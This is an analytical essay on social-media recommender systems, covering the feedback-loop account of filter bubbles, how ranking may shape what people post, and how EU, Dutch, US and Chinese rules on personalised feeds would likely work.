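Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* that the first three terms in their title are too muddled to guide research. They propose studying a loop with three links: what people engage with affects what the recommender shows them, which affects what they think, which in turn affects what they engage with. Researchers would measure engagement, exposure and opinion consistently and test each link.

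One example is a video platform that might be pushing users towards violent extremism. Researchers would first build software to score how extreme each video is. They would measure engagement as the chance that a user watches at least two minutes of a video on offer, exposure as the average extremity of the recommendations, and opinion with a survey about sympathy for violence. To test whether engagement affects exposure, they could use a browser extension to play extreme videos in the background and record how the recommendations changed. To test whether exposure affects opinion, they could add videos to people's recommendations and repeat the survey.

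Stray, Thorburn and Bengani think that each link probably exists but that the effects are often small and depend on the setting. They knew of no study that had demonstrated the whole loop on a real platform.

Small links make a weak loop. In another invented example, one extra unit of engagement with liberal posts adds 0.8 units to the liberal slant of Maria's feed. Each unit of slant moves her opinions by 0.05, and each unit of opinion adds 0.3 to her engagement. One trip around the loop returns g = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.012 of the original increase. The total after many trips is

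1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

which is 1.012, so the loop adds about 1%. If the feed's effect on her opinions were 1 instead of 0.05, the loop would add 32%. The figure that belongs here is the long-run effect of a lasting change in the feed, which experiments of a few weeks or months can't measure.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani also warn against confusing individuals with groups. Regions where people use the internet more may have more political hostility, but the hostile people there aren't necessarily the heavy users. Researchers who assume the two groups are the same commit the ecological fallacy. It is also a mistake to predict what will happen to a whole society from effects on individuals.

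Bruns cites a study which found that polarisation in the United States rose most between 1996 and 2016 in the groups least likely to use the internet, and suggests that social media might therefore reduce polarisation. This comes close to the ecological fallacy, because the study compared groups, and the people within those groups who became more polarised could still have been the ones who went online.

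The feedback model is also incomplete because it assumes that the feed can affect behaviour only by changing what people think. The feed also affects behaviour directly, since people can click only on what they see. In Yu and colleagues' YouTube experiment, people watched more news when YouTube recommended more of it, although their political attitudes didn't measurably change. A feedback loop can therefore narrow what someone watches without changing her mind. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani ask what harm this would do. One possible harm, which Pariser raised in relation to Darfur, is that people may never hear about events they would have cared about.

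Few ethics boards would let researchers recommend violent extremist videos to people to see whether the videos made them more sympathetic to violence. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues avoided increasing even ordinary like-minded content.

### Effects on what people post

A recommender may also change the posts that people write. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that engagement ranking rewards some messages and people learn from this what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. Munger, a political scientist, made a similar argument about the Meta experiments. Munger's model of supply and demand on social media suggests that the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect.

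Experiments on individual users can't detect how ranking changes what people post. Suppose 20% of the political posts on a platform are angry. A chronological feed is then 20% angry, while a ranked feed is 40% angry. People notice that angry posts get more reactions and write more of them, and three years later 40% of posts are angry. The chronological feed is now 40% angry and the ranked feed 60%. An experiment in either year would measure the 20-point gap between the feeds, but not the 20-point rise in both. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, because both groups see posts by people who write for the same audience.

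If Clementson is right, an experiment could find that switching feeds has little effect on opinions even though ranking has changed political debate for everyone. That change wouldn't be a filter bubble, because a general increase in angry posts would affect Democrats and Republicans alike, including those who had turned personalisation off.

The main problem with Clementson's argument is that people would learn what spreads even without ranking. A chronological feed still shows likes and reposts, and newspapers and television channels adjusted their coverage to their audiences long before social media. The argument needs evidence that ranking made the pressure stronger or rewarded different content.

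In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) studied two large panels of Americans who answered surveys and let researchers track their online activity, one around the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Garrett found no significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is evidence against large effects on users' beliefs, but weaker evidence against an effect on the supply of false claims, because claims that begin on social media can also reach people who don't use it.

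Researchers can study what producers do more directly. Srinivasan (2023) used more than two billion Reddit posts from 2005 to 2022 to estimate how people change what they post after one of their posts goes viral. Reddit users are mostly anonymous, which helps to separate the appeal of attention from that of money and social standing. Mummalaneni and colleagues (2026) also study how users respond when their posts get more engagement. But the response to attention is only part of Clementson's argument. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to compare what people post before and after a platform changes its algorithm for a whole country, ideally using a similar country without the change as a control.

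## Laws aimed at personalised feeds

The European Union and China both require large platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and members of the US Congress have proposed a similar rule since 2019. The American proposal, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, rests most directly on the filter bubble hypothesis. JD Supra's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Increase Internet Transparency and Consumer Control Over Content* explains that the bill is named after Pariser's book. Chinese regulators want to prevent "information cocoons", a term Sunstein used in *Infotopia* (2006) for situations in which people hear only what they have chosen and what comforts them. The EU's Digital Services Act also covers illegal content, advertising and risks to public health.

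### The Digital Services Act

The act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Five of its rules matter most here:

- Under Article 27, platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations. If they offer more than one ranking, users must be able to switch easily from the page where the ranked content appears.
- Under Article 38, they must offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.
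- Under Articles 34 and 35, they must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate.
- Under Article 37, they must pay for an independent audit every year.
- Under Article 40, they must give approved researchers access to data about those risks.

Article 27 applies to all but small companies, while the other articles apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A feed that doesn't use profiling doesn't have to be chronological, and could instead be a list of the most popular videos in the country.

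### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Meta offered unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram, but switched users who chose one back to the profiled feed the next time they opened the app. In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta and asked for an urgent ruling before the parliamentary election on 29 October. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the arguments. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. The judges reasoned that a user who moves to another part of the app hasn't decided to go back to profiled recommendations, and that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

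The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easier to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. The case was urgent because of the election campaign, but Dutch voters didn't have the permanent option until Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026.

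On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million. It had also complained that Instagram users wouldn't understand the small arrow that leads to the unprofiled feed, but the judges thought most people would recognise a drop-down menu. Bits of Freedom (2025) also objected that people who chose the unprofiled feed lost direct access to features such as their messages. The court didn't decide whether this was legal, because the group hadn't made a formal claim about it.

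Meta withdrew its main objections from the appeal but plans to raise them in full proceedings, and in May 2026 it took the appeal ruling to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order applies only in the Netherlands. However, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the judges had interpreted existing EU rules rather than created a stricter national one. Courts in other member states could therefore reach the same conclusion. According to Fabbri, the European Commission had issued no guidance by July 2026 on how platforms should design the choice.

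### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission's own challenge to a recommender concerns mental health, not politics. On 6 November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the act. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends.

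The European Commission uses "rabbit hole" to mean repetition, whether or not the videos become more extreme. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose legal videos that broke none of TikTok's rules, because they thought that hundreds of these in a row could do harm that a single one would not. They also concluded that TikTok's remedies didn't work, because refreshing the feed helped only briefly and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

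Pecher and colleagues' audit also found that some subjects can quickly fill a TikTok feed. That doesn't show whether such a feed damages mental health, and outsiders can't check the Commission's answer to that question because it keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok rejected the Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

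The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. This could help someone with an eating disorder who keeps watching diet videos but would rather not see them. But it could also make feeds less politically varied. When Milli and colleagues built Twitter feeds from what people said they wanted, the feeds were less angry but contained fewer posts from the other political side. The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying only on engagement to recommend content to children.

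### The Filter Bubble Transparency Act

Senator John Thune, a Republican, and four other senators from both parties introduced the first version of the *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* in October 2019, according to LegiScan (2019). A House version from 2021 died in committee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Document*, it would have required platforms to tell users when an algorithm used their personal data to rank content, and to provide a prominent icon for switching to an "input-transparent" version. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced the rule.

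Senators later added the proposal to the Kids Online Safety Act. The 2023 and 2024 versions lapsed, but the proposal returned as Title II of US Congress' *S. 1748* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August 2026 with the filter bubble rules included, according to Senator John Thune's *Thune’s Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026). The House had passed its own children's safety package in June by 267 votes to 117, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). Before the bill could become law, the two chambers would still have to settle their differences, as Hagen notes in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

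An input-transparent feed may use information that people provide directly, such as search terms and the accounts they follow, according to ModernAction's *Kids Online Safety Act*. Someone who follows mostly liberal accounts will therefore see a mostly liberal feed. A platform could probably also comply by sorting posts from followed accounts by total likes. People who follow the same accounts would then see the same order, but posts that make people angry could still rise to the top.

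The privacy group EPIC raised a different objection in *Senators Propose Alternative to Opaque Algorithms*, pointing out that the bill wouldn't make companies reveal their algorithms. Users would learn that an algorithm was ranking their feed, but outsiders still couldn't check how it did so.

### China's rules on information cocoons

China's rules on algorithmic recommendations came into force on 1 March 2022. Under Article 17, companies must offer recommendations that don't target personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. They must also let users delete the tags that describe their interests. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies began a roughly three-month campaign against the misuse of algorithms. They told platforms to make recommendations more varied and to stop pushing very similar content at users.

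China's 2022 rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values". A feed there could therefore contain cookery, sport, science and approved news, but no criticism of the government. Its topics would be varied, but it would lack the opposing opinions that Sunstein wanted citizens to encounter.

### What each remedy would probably do

The four main remedies address different parts of the hypothesis.

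| Remedy | Where it applies | Component claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Unprofiled feed | EU, China; proposed in the US | Favours congenial content; less variety; slant grows |
| Forced diversity | China | Less variety |
| Audits and risk assessments | EU | Can test the same three claims as an unprofiled feed, with a suitable benchmark |
| Access to data | EU | Can help to test all four, but opinions also require surveys |

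An unprofiled feed can't use a user's clicks to show her more from her own side. But on Facebook in 2020 and Twitter in 2023, chronological feeds matched users' politics at least as closely as ranked ones, and switching to them had no measurable effect on polarisation. Turning off profiling could have a larger effect on what people see on TikTok, where the algorithm chooses nearly all of it. TikTok's unprofiled feed in Europe shows popular videos, so two people with opposite politics should see much the same ones. If the popular videos favoured one party, both would see that slant.

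Few people may use the option. If 5% of users chose an unprofiled feed and it made their feeds 10 percentage points less congenial, average congeniality across all users would fall by half a percentage point. Those who choose it may also need it least, since people who used X's chronological feed in 2023 were more educated and more interested in news than other users. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often people use such controls. The Dutch order could lead more people to use the option, because they no longer have to repeat their choice every time they open the app.

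A rule requiring diverse content would change more people's feeds, but the evidence suggests it would do little to change their opinions. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content on Facebook by a third without a detectable effect on attitudes. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding reliable news from across the spectrum reduced affective polarisation only slightly. Such a rule could even make people more hostile if it counted attacks on their own party as diverse content. Before the 2024 election, Democratic accounts on TikTok encountered the other side mainly through attacks of this kind.

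Audits don't change a feed unless a regulator acts on them, and their results depend heavily on the method. In Chandio and colleagues' tests, for example, YouTube's recommendations were much less varied at the tenth step than at the first. A platform that could choose where its auditor stopped could pick the more flattering result. Regulators could avoid this by fixing the viewing history, the number of steps and the benchmark in advance, and repeating the audit whenever the algorithm changes.

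Platform data could show what audits miss, such as which recommendations real people ignored and which posts they never saw. To find out whether feeds change opinions, researchers would also need surveys and experiments, but Article 40 doesn't entitle them to alter anyone's feed. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that researchers' access to data at TikTok and other platforms didn't work properly (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

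With better access, researchers could use the Dutch ruling for a rare test of a rule that applies to a whole country. Since January 2026, Dutch users have been able to keep an unprofiled feed on Facebook and Instagram, but the order doesn't cover users in Belgium. Researchers could compare what people in the two countries see and post before and after the change, though this would work only if enough Dutch users had switched.

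### A questionnaire for auditors

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks to elections but doesn't specify how to measure a filter bubble. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu, 2026, *Internet Policy Review*) proposes a questionnaire called Bubblemetrix. Between 15 March and 21 April 2025, shortly before Romania's presidential election, 451 Romanian Facebook users completed it. Participants found the survey through social media and personal contacts, and only 6.8% of those who opened it finished.

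The questionnaire has four scales of eight statements each, which people rate from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (completely true). The scales cover awareness of the algorithm, the perceived diversity of sources, ideological homogeneity together with confirmation bias, and repeated engagement. One statement is that opinions in the feed reinforce the person's existing beliefs. A fifth scale, on exposure to echo chambers, was too inconsistent to keep.

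Bubblemetrix measures participants' perceptions. Nobody recorded what appeared in their feeds, so the results can't show whether Facebook favoured posts that matched their views, reduced variety or became more slanted over time. Opariuc-Dan and colleagues acknowledge that perceptions may differ from logged exposure, and recommend combining the questionnaire with behavioural data. They nevertheless conclude that the platform's design plays a decisive role in reinforcing people's views, which a survey taken at one moment can't establish.

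The study's main finding is that people who understand the algorithm can still be in a bubble, so teaching users about algorithms won't be enough. The abstract describes the largest of the study's three groups of participants as young people with high awareness and strong confirmation bias, but the detailed results contradict this. The group that fits the description scored 1.3 to 2 standard deviations above average on all four scales, while the other two scored close to average. If the high-scoring group contained half of the participants, the overall average would be far above zero, so it must be the smallest group, with about 7% of participants, or roughly 33 people.

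These 33 people also reported unusually diverse sources and unusually one-sided feeds. Both could be true, but some of them may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

Opariuc-Dan and colleagues suggest a better way to judge a platform's remedies. They want auditors to check whether a change helps the users most at risk, and not only whether it reduces harmful content overall. This would help because an average can hide a large effect on a few people. To identify those users, auditors would need records of their feeds as well as their answers.

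### Reasons to regulate without filter bubbles

The Dutch judges based their ruling on users' freedom to choose how they gather information, which matters even if the profiled feed is perfectly balanced, so they didn't have to decide whether anyone was in a filter bubble. Maartje Knaap of Bits of Freedom objects to "a handful of American tech billionaires" determining how people see the world. Her objection, too, is about who has the power to shape a feed, whatever it currently contains. Researchers need transparency and access to data to test the filter bubble hypothesis, so both are useful even if it is false.

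A rule based on a weak premise can still do harm. In 2020, Facebook's chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources than its algorithmic feed, although Meta's emergency measures may have exaggerated the difference. Once platforms offer an unprofiled feed, lawmakers may also believe they have dealt with polarisation and pay less attention to hostile posts, even though there is better evidence that these affect how people feel about the other party.

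Forced diversity is the hardest remedy to defend without the filter bubble hypothesis. Users don't choose it, so a right to control one's feed can't justify it. Somebody also has to decide which opinions count as different and how many of each a person should see. In China the government has that power. A democratic government would have to give it to a regulator or to the platforms.
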